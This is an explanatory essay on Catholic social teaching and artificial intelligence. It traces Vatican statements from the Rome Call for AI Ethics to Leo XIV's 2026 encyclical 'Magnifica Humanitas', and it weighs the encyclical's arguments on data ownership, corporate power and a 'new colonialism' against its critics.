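# Papal warnings about AI and inequality, and the claim that AI companies could bring a new colonialism

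## Catholic social teaching and the weight of a papal document

Catholic social teaching is the Catholic Church's teaching on work, property, the state and the economy. Its modern form begins in 1891 with Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the condition of industrial workers. The latest large addition is Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), a letter on artificial intelligence. In it the pope criticises the concentration of data and computing power (the specialised chips and data centres that AI needs) in a few hands, and writes that colonialism "assumes new forms" when someone appropriates data. Scholars and journalists had already made a similar charge, that AI companies take data, labour and minerals from poorer countries much as empires once took land and crops.

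Whether AI companies could bring a new colonialism depends mostly on facts that have nothing to do with religion. A pope's warning about it carries more weight in some kinds of document than in others.

### How binding the documents are

Both letters are encyclicals. Church Life Journal's *A Very Short Guide to Understanding the Scope, Purpose, and Doctrinal Weight* defines an encyclical as a letter from the pope to all the bishops, who pass it on to the faithful, and counts it as part of his ordinary teaching. "Ordinary" here distinguishes a pope's regular teaching from the rare infallible definition, which settles a doctrine permanently.

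Popes and Vatican departments also publish many lower-ranking texts, including the departments' doctrinal notes and the pope's speeches and messages, such as those marking an annual day of prayer. Catholic outlets differ slightly in how they rank Church documents. EWTN, an American Catholic broadcaster, starts its list with the motu proprio, a document that a pope issues on his own initiative, while InfoVaticana's *What types of pontifical documents are there?* (2025) puts it fifth. Both lists put encyclicals near the top. InfoVaticana ranks messages lower, and EWTN ranks speeches below letters and decrees.

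A document's rank is only a first clue to its weight, though. *Lumen Gentium* (1964), a document of the Second Vatican Council, says Catholics owe the pope a "religious submission of mind and will" even when he is not speaking infallibly. It lists three signs of how much weight he intends a statement to carry: the character of the document, how often he repeats the doctrine, and his manner of speaking. By these criteria, a point that a pope makes repeatedly in speeches could count for more than a passing remark in an encyclical.

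The Vatican (1990) went into more detail in an instruction for theologians. Catholics must believe, as a matter of faith, whatever the church solemnly declares that God has revealed, and must firmly hold whatever else it teaches definitively. Teaching that is not definitive calls for the religious submission just mentioned, which must be inward, not just outward silence. The instruction also covers judgments "in the prudential order", which mix firm principles with guesses about circumstances. It concedes that some documents containing such judgments "might not be free from all deficiencies", and that a theologian may question their timing, form or even content. But loyal acceptance remains the rule, and nobody may conclude from particular mistakes that the church is habitually wrong.

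Under the same instruction, documents from the Vatican's doctrinal office, including doctrinal notes, share in the pope's ordinary teaching if he has expressly approved them. According to InfoVaticana, Catholics owe a pope's homilies respect but not religious assent, except where he restates teaching that is already binding.

An encyclical about AI contains both principles and prudential judgments, sometimes in the same paragraph. Leo XIV writes that the social function of property is "a doctrine of the Church" and not just a theological opinion, so a Catholic who thinks owners owe nothing to anybody else is rejecting church teaching. Catholics have much more freedom to disagree with the pope's reading of the market for computer chips. He allows for such disagreement by repeating Pope Francis's remark that on many specific questions the church does not claim to offer "a definitive opinion",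 and by warning that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. The comparison between data companies and colonisers rests on present facts and a reading of history, so it looks much closer to a prudential judgment than to a doctrine, and a loyal Catholic can probably dispute it.

Governments and companies respond to papal documents even though they owe the pope no assent, partly because popes now write for them too. *Pacem in Terris*, issued by John XXIII in 1963, was the first social encyclical addressed to all people of good will, and Leo XIV also addresses them. Much of the argument in these letters appeals to reason and common experience, so a reader can accept it without accepting the theology. Leo XIV also says he does not want to take over the work of the state or supply technical solutions.

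A papal document also carries weight for more worldly reasons. The Holy See, meaning the pope and the central government of the church, exchanges ambassadors with most of the world's states and is an observer at the United Nations. The church has well over a billion members, who vote, buy things and work for technology companies. It is hard to say how much each of these factors matters. Ministers and executives can praise an encyclical with little effort or risk, so their praise is weak evidence that they will do anything differently.

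### Wages, unions and property in 1891

Leo XIII was writing about workers who had lost the protection of the old craft guilds in the previous century and had gained nothing in its place. He wrote that a small number of very rich men had laid on the poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself".

He fairly states the employers' reply to this. They argued that wages are set by free agreement, so an employer who pays what he promised has done his part, and the state should step in only if one side breaks the agreement.

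Leo XIII replies that work is both personal and necessary. It is personal because a worker's strength is his own, and if that were all, he could accept any wage, or none. But work is also necessary because a poor man has no other way to stay alive. Someone who must work in order to eat cannot easily turn down a bad offer, so his agreement to a wage does not make it just. Pay must at least support a "frugal and well-behaved wage-earner". A worker who accepts worse conditions out of necessity, or for fear of something worse, is a victim of "force and injustice" even if he signed a contract. The argument also applies outside factories, since companies accused of exploiting people very often point to a contract or a consent form. By Leo XIII's reasoning, judging that consent requires asking what would have happened to the person who refused.

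He preferred to leave pay and hours to workers' associations or joint boards, with the state stepping in only if needed. He considered forming such associations a natural right, so governments could not ban unions in general, though they could stop one with an unlawful or dangerous purpose. He wanted more of these associations. He also wanted limits on working hours and child labour, and he held that the poor had a special claim on the law's protection because the rich have other ways to protect themselves.

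Leo XIII rejected socialism outright, arguing first that it would harm workers. If a labourer saves his pay and buys a plot of land, the land is his wages in another form, so a state that takes the land takes his wages. Leo added that people have a natural right to property older than any state, that common ownership would remove the reason to work hard, and that it would put the government in charge of the family. He wanted as many workers as possible to become owners. He also thought some inequality was natural and denied that the classes were born enemies, so reading him as a radical ignores much of what he wrote.

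Leo XIII and Leo XIV differ in how they emphasise the right to private property. Leo XIII calls the "inviolability of private property" the first principle for anyone who wants to help the masses, while Leo XIV quotes with approval the statement that Christian tradition never recognised the right to private property as "absolute or inviolable". Leo XIV presents the history of the teaching as continuous growth, and the older letter contains support for this view, since Leo XIII also says that God gave the earth to mankind in general and that the state may control the use of property for the public good. Still, the emphasis has changed considerably, and an argument for sharing data or algorithms relies heavily on the later emphasis.

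Leo XIV chose his name with this letter in mind. He explained the choice to the cardinals on 10 May 2025, two days after his election and a year before the encyclical, in a speech that appears in L'Osservatore Romano's *Christ our Hope* (2025). He had several reasons, but the main one was that Leo XIII had addressed "the social question" during the first great industrial revolution. He said the church now had to respond to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI, which posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour".

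### The principles

Six terms come up often in the Vatican's writing about AI. The definitions here follow Leo XIV, who calls Catholic social teaching as a whole "Social Doctrine". The examples are everyday ones.

Human dignity is the worth every person has simply by existing, regardless of what they can do, what they earn or what they have done. A hospital respects it when its staff treat an unconscious stranger with no money as carefully as they treat a paying patient. Leo XIV bases human dignity on the belief that God creates and loves each person. Many people who reject that belief still accept that everyone has this worth, and most of the later argument depends only on that.

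The common good is the set of social conditions that lets people, alone and in groups, flourish more fully and more easily. Leo XIV insists that it is more than the sum of private benefits. A town's sewers, for example, keep each household healthy only if the neighbours have drains too.

The universal destination of goods is the principle that the world's goods are meant for everyone. Private property is legitimate but subordinate to that purpose. The owner of the only working well in a drought may keep it, but he may not let his neighbours die of thirst. Leo XIV says the principle covers immaterial and cultural goods as well as soil, water and air.

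Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the level closest to the people they affect, while higher levels support the lower ones. For example, a village runs its own school, and the national government helps pay for a teacher if the village cannot afford one. Pius XI set out the principle systematically in 1931, when he was criticising both totalitarian states and the concentration of economic power. Leo XIV says that the state has to act so that families, associations and local communities can do their part, which rules out reading subsidiarity as small government, as people sometimes do.

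Solidarity means recognising that each person's future is tied to everyone else's and being determined to act on it. Miners practise it when they pay into a fund for the families of colleagues who die underground. Leo XIV pairs it with subsidiarity, or local control, because he thinks local control alone ends up protecting particular interests, and solidarity alone turns into welfare that leaves people with no responsibility of their own.

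The technocratic paradigm is a diagnosis rather than a principle. Pope Francis used the phrase in *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment, for the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit alone decide personal, social and economic questions. Care home managers show this habit when they cut every conversation with residents because talking does not show up in the figures. The criticism concerns what people leave out of a decision, so it is compatible with valuing technology, which Leo XIV says has greatly improved human life.

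### What goes into an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers. Developers do not write those numbers by hand, which is why Leo XIV calls such systems more "cultivated" than "built". They start with text, pictures, recordings and computer code, much of it made by people who never dealt with the company. Specialised chips process this data repeatedly, adjusting the numbers until the model predicts the data well. Data workers, who are paid to label data, rate the model's answers or moderate content, supply examples and corrections that the raw data lacks. The chips sit in data centres, whose equipment depends on mined minerals such as copper, tantalum and cobalt. The chips and their cooling systems run on electricity, and many sites also use water for cooling. All of this takes capital, in the billions of dollars for the largest projects, and the investors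 who provide it expect the returns. The people who supply the other inputs may live far from the investors, and they may or may not receive any of the money.

### Colonialism, neocolonialism and dependence

In its ordinary historical sense, colonialism means that one power rules another people's territory, usually after taking it by force, and uses the land, labour and trade there for its own benefit. That power can be a company. The English East India Company, which was owned by shareholders, won the right to collect the taxes of Bengal in 1765 and kept an army. The church also played a part in colonialism. Alexander VI divided the New World between Spain and Portugal in the bull *Inter Caetera*, which Church Life Journal lists among the most solemn papal documents.

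Critics use the word neocolonialism for outside control of a formally independent country. Kwame Nkrumah, the first president of Ghana, made the word famous in a 1965 book. He argued that such a state has a flag and a government, but foreigners direct its economy and, through the economy, its policy. A standard example is the CFA franc, a currency that many former French colonies in Africa share. For decades its members had to deposit half or more of their foreign reserves with the French Treasury. Defenders of the arrangement reply that France guaranteed the currency in return and that this kept inflation low. The two sides mostly agree on these facts but disagree about whether the members had a real choice.

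Economic dependence is weaker still. A country is dependent when its prosperity relies on buyers, lenders or suppliers that it cannot influence or easily replace. Dependence can do great harm even when nobody has done wrong. In the early 1970s, Zambia earned nearly all its export income from copper. Its government had taken majority ownership of the mines, so no foreign company was giving it orders, but the fall in the copper price in the mid-1970s still wrecked its finances.

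Claims of dependence, neocolonialism and colonialism therefore need different evidence. A claim of dependence requires evidence that a country lacks alternatives. A claim of neocolonialism also requires evidence that an outsider uses that lack of alternatives to steer what the country does. Colonialism in the full sense requires rule over a territory, and no AI company taxes a province or keeps an army. Anyone who applies the word "colonialism" to AI must either mean it loosely or argue, as the theorists of "data colonialism" do, that colonialism was always essentially about extraction and that rule was only a means to it.

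## What the Vatican said about AI before the encyclical, 2020 to early 2026

A Vatican archbishop signed a joint statement on AI with Microsoft and IBM six years before Leo XIV linked the appropriation of data to colonialism. In the years between, Pope Francis asked for a binding treaty on AI, and two Vatican departments criticised the power of a few large companies. The Vatican kept its older approaches as it added new ones.

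### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

American technology companies and the Vatican began talking in 2016 or 2017, according to Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025) includes Benanti's account of a private audience in 2019, where a technology leader took out a speech by Francis on young people and digital technology, with passages highlighted, and told him "we are scared too". Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) quotes Francis's warning to technology leaders that year about "a form of barbarism dictated by the law of the strongest".

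These talks led to the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), a short statement of principles from the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body of scholars who study bioethics. The academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, signed it on 28 February 2020 with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization; and Paola Pisano, Italy's innovation minister. Fortune (2020) pointed out that Facebook, Google and Amazon were "notably absent".

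Benanti says the organisers put "Rome" rather than "Vatican" in the title so that people outside the church could accept the text. Muslim and Jewish representatives signed in 2023, and leaders of many other religions signed at Hiroshima in July 2024. Cisco's chief executive also signed in April 2024 (Vatican, 2024), and Qualcomm and Salesforce followed in 2025.

The Call has six principles:

- Transparency: people must be able to understand AI systems.
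- Inclusion: the systems must take everyone's needs into account, so that everyone can benefit.
- Responsibility: somebody must always answer for what a machine does.
- Impartiality: the systems must not follow or create biases.
- Reliability: they must work dependably.
- Security and privacy: they must be secure and respect users' privacy.

Work comes up mainly in the introduction. The signatories "committed to request" AI whose "sole goal" is neither higher profits nor gradually replacing workers. This promise is weak because a company that replaces its staff both to raise profits and to speed up its service has more than one goal, so it has arguably kept its word. It is also odd for companies that build AI to promise to *request* a certain kind of AI.

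On inequality, the signatories agree that AI should benefit everyone and that nobody should use it to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable. This covers how people use a finished system, but does not obviously cover the data workers who help make one. The Call never mentions these workers, how few companies control the technology, or who owns the data and chips.

The Call asks for new regulation, especially of technologies such as facial recognition that carry a higher risk to human rights. It also suggests a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic and purpose of a system that makes decisions about them. But it has no means of enforcement. Under the conditions on the Rome Call's *Join Us* page, organisations must make concrete commitments, promote the principles and report on what they have done. They must also not have acted against the principles in the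 past. The page mentions no outside checks or penalties. In return, an organisation joins a network and gets "visibility" for its endorsement on the Call's website.

### Did the companies get moral credit for nothing?

Critics raised this problem as soon as the companies signed. In the Axios report, Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, argued that technology companies need binding, detailed policies that hold them accountable. The same report quoted the journalist Karen Hao on "ethics-washing", in which superficial promises replace action, though Hao had written this the year before about AI guidelines in general, not the Rome Call. The Next Web applied the term to the Call and reported the suspicion that such programmes help companies ward off regulation. Fortune noted that Microsoft and IBM already belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry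 body that had its own ethical principles and that some critics accused of using its influence to weaken regulation.

IBM expected to benefit. In the Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2020), Kelly predicts that society will trust AI more when people see the companies behind it "directly addressing questions of trust and responsibility". There is nothing sinister about a company wanting trust, but a ceremony with an archbishop is an easy way to gain it.

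The organisers have mostly replied by making more modest claims for the Call. A spokesperson for the academy told Axios that it was a "first step toward awareness and engagement". Benanti told Heuer (2025), in *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*, that it "isn't a normative framework" and that "we are not giving anyone a stamp of approval". He hopes companies will align their work with the principles, for instance by making engineers take ethics classes. He told Tews that the Call is a cultural movement that will have succeeded when nobody needs it any more. Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, who now heads the academy, is more ambitious. When Salesforce signed, he said in a Rome Call (2025) press release that the aim was to go beyond "stating abstract ethical principles" and put ethics into practice.

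Benanti's answer addresses the complaint that the Call doesn't bind anyone, since he says it was never meant to. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about moral credit, because a signing ceremony at the Vatican looks like approval whatever the organisers intend. At Salesforce's ceremony, Pegoraro praised companies like it as "ideally positioned" to put the principles into practice.

"At no cost" is slightly unfair, because signatories agree to report on their work and critics can quote the text against them. The suspicion about regulation is also hard to reconcile with a document that asks for more regulation. Evidence that a signatory changed or dropped a product because of the Call would settle the matter, and ethics classes for engineers are much weaker evidence than that.

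### Francis asks for a treaty

By the end of 2023, Francis was no longer willing to rely on the companies' good intentions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis (2023) writes that it is not enough to presume that the people who design algorithms will act ethically. He wants official bodies to examine the ethical issues and protect the people AI affects. He also urges nations to adopt "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI, a more specific request than the Rome Call's general appeal for regulation. He asks that the poor and powerless have a voice in debates about regulation.

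Francis is also blunter about work in this message. He writes that AI is rapidly taking over jobs that only people used to do, and sees a serious danger of "disproportionate benefit for the few" while many others become poorer. He wants the international community to make job security and just wages a high priority. He also warns that under the technocratic paradigm, inequalities could grow out of proportion and a few people could accumulate knowledge and wealth, which would endanger democracy and peace.

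Francis comes close to the later argument about data in one passage. He writes that algorithms can "extract data" from the traces people leave online, often without their knowledge, and that others then use this data to control people's habits for commercial or political purposes. He objects here to the manipulation. He lists data ownership among the areas of grave risk but does not discuss who should own the data.

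Benanti, who served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, admits that a treaty would be hard to enforce. He told Heuer that "we have no solution" to enforcement, because there is no global police force and every country has its autonomy, but he still thinks something is better than nothing.

### The speech to the G7

Six months later Francis spoke to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, at their summit in southern Italy. According to the USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, he had time to read only part of the speech aloud, but the full text went into the official record. That text is Francis (2024), *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*.

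This speech has more about inequality between countries than either earlier text. Francis thinks AI could open up access to knowledge and take over exhausting work, but could also bring "greater injustice between advanced and developing nations", or between dominant and oppressed classes. The one cause he gives is that ever more powerful microchips have helped a "few nations" to dominate the use of AI. So a pope was already pointing to computing power as a source of inequality in June 2024, although he was talking about countries, not companies. He mentions corporations only as "key players" who can support the Rome Call.

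Francis also argues that no technology is neutral, because each one is "an arrangement of power" that lets certain people do certain things and stops others from doing different things. Benanti, whose ideas fed into the speech, gives the example of a metro station. When planners choose where to put it, they decide who can easily use the metro, even if the trains run perfectly well. If Francis is right, a company that sells a fair and reliable AI system still has to answer for how the system distributes power, an issue that the six principles of the Rome Call barely address.

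He asks the politicians to act, since "the onus is on politics" to create the conditions for using AI well. His most specific demand is a ban on autonomous weapons. He does not repeat his request for a treaty on AI in general. He praises the Rome Call as a set of principles that different cultures and religions can share, and evidently sees no conflict between working with companies and calling on governments to regulate them.

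### *Antiqua et Nova*

The longest of these texts is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note of 117 numbered paragraphs from the departments for doctrine and for culture and education. Much of it explains how human intelligence differs from AI. Francis approved the note two weeks before its publication on 28 January 2025, so it has more authority than the Rome Call. These are the main paragraphs on work, inequality and the power of companies:

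| Paragraph | Subject | Main claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | Inequality | AI could create new forms of poverty and widen existing gaps, including gaps in political influence |
| 53 | Power | A few companies have power over mainstream AI applications and could use it to manipulate opinion for their own gain |
| 54 | Inequality | Technology that makes inequality worse is not true progress |
| 64 | Power | Large AI companies might keep the value AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it |
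| 66 | Work | AI can raise productivity, create jobs and free people for more inventive tasks |
| 67 | Work | AI often makes workers adapt to machines, and can deskill them and put them under surveillance |
| 68 | Work | If AI replaces workers, a few people may gain while many become poorer, and human labour may lose its economic value |
| 69 | Work | Work should serve the whole person as well as profit |
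| 70 | Work | AI should assist human judgment and not replace it, and job security and just wages should be a high priority |
| 76 | Inequality | AI in health care could favour the rich, who already get better care |

In paragraph 67, the departments write that current approaches to AI can "deskill workers", let software watch over them and confine them to "rigid and repetitive tasks". They call this a paradox because companies advertise AI as a way of freeing people from dull work. A call-centre worker, for example, might keep her job but have software that writes every answer and times every call. She would need less skill than before, her employer would know more about what she does, and her day would be more monotonous. A count of jobs lost and gained would not show these changes. Leo XIV repeats the departments' warning in paragraph 150 of *Magnifica Humanitas*.

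The document offers little evidence for the warning. The footnote to paragraph 67 cites a speech and an encyclical by Francis, but no research on workplaces. Paragraph 52 quotes Francis's remark that "evidence to date suggests" digital technologies have increased inequality, but the source is another of his speeches. The claims may well be true, but a sceptic would need to look elsewhere for the data.

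The paragraphs on power go further than anything in the Rome Call. In paragraph 53, the departments reason that nobody can fully oversee the enormous datasets behind AI, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable and easier for a powerful company to abuse its position. Their economic point in paragraph 64 is that if every shop and hospital rents AI from the same few suppliers, those suppliers may take most of the gains. In both paragraphs, the departments criticize concentrated ownership and its effects without questioning a company's right to own its data and algorithms. Leo XIV questioned that right only in the encyclical, where he applies the universal destination of goods to data and algorithms.

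The departments write little about the people and materials behind AI. Paragraph 96 covers the energy and water that AI uses, and paragraph 105 mentions in passing that AI is "sustained through human labor". They write nothing about who does that labour or what it pays.

The request for a binding treaty does not appear here either. Francis had not repeated it, so by this point it looked more like a single appeal than a settled position. Leo XIV later revived part of it. Reuters' *Pope Leo calls for AI systems that don't foster divisions* (2026) reports that he urged international regulation of the AI industry in his encyclical.

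### Leo XIV's first year

Leo XIV raised AI in public on his third day as pope, when he explained his choice of name to the cardinals. That August he spoke to a network of Catholic legislators whose meeting had the theme "Major Power Politics, Corporate Dominions and the Future of Human Flourishing". His speech, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2025), lists "the unprecedented influence of global corporations and technologies" among the upheavals of the time, alongside shifting alliances and violent conflicts, but does not mention AI by name.

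He answers with an idea from Saint Augustine, who wrote as Roman society was breaking down. Augustine described two "cities", one devoted to power and prestige and the other to justice and humility, and thought that both exist in every society. Leo XIV asks the legislators to help build a world in which conscience restrains power and the law serves human dignity. He proposes no particular law, but he treats corporate power as a problem for lawmakers as well as for executives' consciences, continuing the argument Francis made to the G7.

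Salesforce signed the Rome Call two months later, in October 2025, so the Vatican was still promoting voluntary principles as its criticism of the companies sharpened. This is probably partly because different offices were involved. The Academy for Life and a foundation attached to it kept recruiting companies, while the popes and the doctrinal department wrote about power and inequality. Vatican documents now describe firms like those that sign the Call as part of the problem.

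The Rome Call, the peace message, the G7 speech, *Antiqua et Nova* and the address to the legislators do not use the language of colonialism, so the passage on it in *Magnifica Humanitas* was a departure from them. Francis did use that language on other subjects. In Kinshasa in January 2023, he condemned the "economic colonialism" that had followed political colonialism in Africa. On AI, he came closest in the G7 speech, where he warned that it could strengthen "a dominant culture's advantage" and impose uniform cultural and economic models on everyone. This warning concerns cultural domination, and he does not accuse anyone of taking data from poorer countries.

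### The Vatican commission on AI

Leo XIV set up a commission on AI in May 2026, one day after he signed the encyclical and nine days before he published it. He did so through a rescript, a written record of a decision a pope makes in an audience. The commission's seven members are all Vatican bodies. Four are departments, called dicasteries, that deal with human development, doctrine, culture and education, and communication. The other three are the Academy for Life and the pontifical academies for the natural and the social sciences.

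The members take turns coordinating the work for a year each. The development department, under Cardinal Michael Czerny, goes first. Its work includes poverty and migration, so the choice suggests Leo XIV wants the commission to begin with AI's social effects. The commission also brings together the academy that launched the Rome Call and the two departments that wrote *Antiqua et Nova*. It can help them agree on a common approach, but it has no authority over companies or governments.

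## The encyclical on who owns data, algorithms and computing power

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*. It came out ten days later, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). *Antiqua et Nova*, an earlier document from two Vatican departments, had not questioned companies' right to own their data and algorithms. Leo XIV accepts that right but argues that it has limits.

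### The presentation

Leo XIV was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, according to the National Catholic Reporter. The National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of 'Magnifica Humanitas'* describes the event as the Vatican's biggest of its kind since the release of *Laudato Si'* in 2015. Chris Olah, a 33-year-old atheist, sat among the cardinals and theologians. He co-founded Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. The event was far more public than the earlier talks between church leaders and Silicon Valley executives, which the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* calls the "Minerva Dialogues".

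Anthropic published Olah's speech as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026). Olah said that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under pressures that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", and he asked for critics whom those pressures could not influence. He added that a handful of wealthy nations dominate AI development and that the world has no mechanism for sharing the gains. These admissions deserve some weight because they don't flatter his company. But he did not discuss who should own data or models, the part of the pope's argument that could harm Anthropic the most.

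A commentary from the Berggruen Institute says that Olah's presence highlighted the power of private technology companies, and calls the invitation smart because it ensured that technology leaders would hear the message. Both points seem right. The old worry about companies gaining moral credit at the Vatican also applies here, since taking part in a launch commits a company to even less than signing the Rome Call.

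### The argument about ownership

The argument is mainly in paragraphs 65 to 67 and paragraph 108. It has five steps:

1. The world's goods exist for everyone, and this applies to "immaterial and cultural goods" as well as material ones.
2. Private property is legitimate, but it is "always subordinate" to that purpose.
3. The goods that exist for everyone now include "patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data".
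4. If these goods stay in a few hands "without adequate forms of sharing and access", this contradicts the first step and widens the gap between people who can take part in the digital economy and people who cannot.
5. Private owners therefore cannot have sole control of data. The law must regulate its ownership, and people should "think creatively" about managing it as a common or shared good.

The first two steps are old teaching. The blogger twitchard (2026), in *The Pope vs. Market Ideology*, raises the natural objection that business owners should be free to do what they like with their own property. Leo XIV answers that the church has seen property as a way of looking after goods so that they serve the common good better. On this view an owner is something like a steward, so a critic of a data company has to prove only that its way of holding the data serves people badly, even if it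 got the data honestly.

Leo XIV also gives the first step, the universal destination of goods, a higher rank than it had before. John Pinheiro of the Acton Institute, an American think tank that defends free markets on religious grounds, notes that the church's official compendium of social teaching names four fundamental principles: human dignity, the common good, subsidiarity and solidarity. He thinks Leo XIV puts the universal destination of goods on a par with those four, which he considers a development of doctrine. A Catholic who dislikes the conclusion about data would therefore do better to dispute the later steps of the argument.

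In the fourth step, Leo XIV objects to concentration *without adequate sharing*, so a company could own a great deal and still satisfy him if it let others use enough of it. The pro-market Consumer Choice Center's *Pope Leo, open source tech champion?* identifies paragraph 67 as the most important part for people who care about innovation. A company that releases an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, seems to share an algorithm in the sense Leo means. But it doesn't share the hardware, and it may not share the data.

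### Are algorithms like land and water?

The third step is the most doubtful. Unlike soil, water and air, algorithms are made by people, often at great expense. Leo XIII argued that a worker's land is his wages in another form, and a programmer could use the same argument to defend her ownership of code. Other people can also write a new algorithm, whereas villagers with only one well in a drought cannot make more water.

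An algorithm can serve a million more people without its owner having any less of it, so an owner who refuses to share it cannot claim scarcity. The owner has to argue instead that he would never have made it without the prospect of profit. Robert Atkinson of ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, makes this argument. In *The Pope’s AI Encyclical Marks the Triumph of Social Capitalism Over Neoliberalism*, Atkinson (2026) accuses the pope of hostility to growth and large businesses. In the second part of the essay, which ITIF published a week later, he argues that weaker intellectual property rights would give people cheaper drugs and software now but fewer new ones later.

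This is a serious argument, but it defends ownership by its benefits to the public, which is close to what Leo XIV says in his second step. Patents already work this way. A state grants an inventor a temporary monopoly, usually for twenty years, in return for publishing the invention. Hardly anyone thinks a patent is an absolute right. The dispute is over how long and how strong the protection should be, and Leo XIV does not say. His demand for "adequate forms of sharing and access" is much weaker than the elimination of intellectual property that Atkinson claims he wants.

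Chips and data centres are scarce because a chip that is busy with one company's model cannot train another's at the same time. The comparison with water therefore works better for computing power than for algorithms, even though the owners have paid billions for it. The things on Leo XIV's list differ so much that a single rule for all of them would probably be a bad one.

He also argues that data is "the product of many contributors". A memo on how to pay people for their data, which circulated among Anthropic's leaders in the summer of 2021, supports him. It later became public as an exhibit in the lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic*. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* quotes the memo's opening claim that large companies use "distributed human labor" to train AI, concentrate the profits and eventually make that labour obsolete. The memo also predicted that if nothing changed,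 creators would get angry and try to wall off their work.

But contributing to something does not automatically make a person its owner. A bakery's customers help produce its sales records, and nobody thinks the records belong to them. It also matters whether the contributors agreed and what they got in return. Internet companies can answer that users get free services. Atkinson, writing for ITIF, adds that users in rich countries subsidise those in poorer ones, where advertising earns less. That is a reasonable defence of a social network, but it doesn't apply to a novelist whose book a company used as training data without asking her. The contributors' case is strongest in situations like hers.

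Atkinson also warns that making all data open would end free services. But data can be "common or shared" without being open. Patients might want a trust to control their medical records and decide which researchers can use them, so that the records are neither public nor for sale.

Mathias Risse, a Harvard philosopher who works on human rights, reached much the same conclusion about data as the encyclical, but from secular premises rather than a belief in creation. He argues that American law makes a basic mistake in treating data as a private commodity, since many people produce it together and its uses affect the public.

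### Subsidiarity as a limit on companies

Subsidiarity, the principle of keeping decisions local, is usually applied to governments, but in paragraph 71 Leo XIV applies it to companies as well. He writes that platforms set the conditions for access, decide what is visible and shape people's economic opportunities, and that nobody should impose such decisions "from above in an opaque and unilateral manner". For example, a village workshop that sells through an online marketplace can lose most of its customers overnight when the marketplace changes its ranking formula. Nobody in the village has a say in the change, and the workshop's owner may never find out what happened.

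Leo XIV extends the principle because companies, not states, now control "platforms, infrastructure, data and computing power". The New Digest's *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good*, a legal commentary on the encyclical, treats this as a serious challenge to constitutional thinking that has assumed the state is the main threat to people's rights.

ITIF's *The Vatican's "AI Monopolies" Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026) takes the opposite view of the tradition. It argues that the church has used subsidiarity to limit state power, not private power, and that private arrangements generally fit the principle better than regulation does. The history only partly supports this, because Pius XI also had concentrated economic power in mind when he set out the principle. ITIF grants that he criticised abuses of financial power but says he never condemned large firms for being large.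 Leo XIV does not condemn firms for their size either.

A better reason for doubt is that people can leave a company more easily than a state. Leo XIV's extension should be more convincing where leaving is harder. Most people can switch chatbots in a few minutes, but the workshop cannot switch marketplaces if all its customers use the same one.

ITIF also finds it curious that someone who believes in subsidiarity wants international rules for AI. But subsidiarity allows a higher authority to act when a lower one cannot cope, and a small country has little power over a foreign company. Still, ITIF is right to ask for evidence first that national laws cannot do the job.

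Libertarians like the principle but not how the pope applies it. *Magnifica Humanitas, AI, and the State*, in Mises Wire, criticizes him for warning about mass data collection without naming states as possible culprits, and then asking those same states to write the rules. Risse, whose politics are very different, similarly notes that Leo XIV never mentions China by name, although its government has exported AI surveillance systems to dozens of other governments. The gap is probably real, since critics with such different politics both notice it. But the Mises article goes too far in concluding that nobody, legislators included, should ever write rules for everyone, because markets themselves need common rules on property and contracts.

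### Why "alignment" is not enough

AI developers use the word "alignment" to mean making a model behave in accordance with human values. Leo XIV argues in paragraph 107 that making AI more moral is "not enough if that morality is determined by a few", though he does not oppose alignment itself. He also wants people to be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and judge them by "shared standards of social justice".

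When someone asks a chatbot about euthanasia, its developer has already decided whether it should give an opinion, which arguments it should mention and when it should refuse to answer. The staff who made those decisions may have been careful and well-meaning, but they made them for users in many countries with different laws and religions. Olah said at the presentation that choosing a model's character is a question for religion, philosophy and society at large. In practice, whoever owns the model makes that choice, so Leo XIV's point about alignment follows from his point about ownership.

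Governments can also be the "few". Risse sees the same problem in the Trump administration's executive order on "woke AI", which he thinks used the language of neutrality to enshrine one ideology. An unbeliever might add that the Catholic Church does not share decisions widely either, since the pope and bishops define its moral teaching. Catholics can at least read what their church teaches and know who taught it, while a chatbot's users often cannot tell what its developer decided. Open discussion would help with that, but Leo XIV does not say who would take part or what would happen if they disagreed.

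### What "disarming" AI means

The most quoted demand in the encyclical is that AI must be "disarmed". Leo XIV said in his speech at the presentation (*Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026) that he had deliberately chosen a strong word to attract attention. He compared AI to nuclear energy, which must also serve everyone and needs public control.

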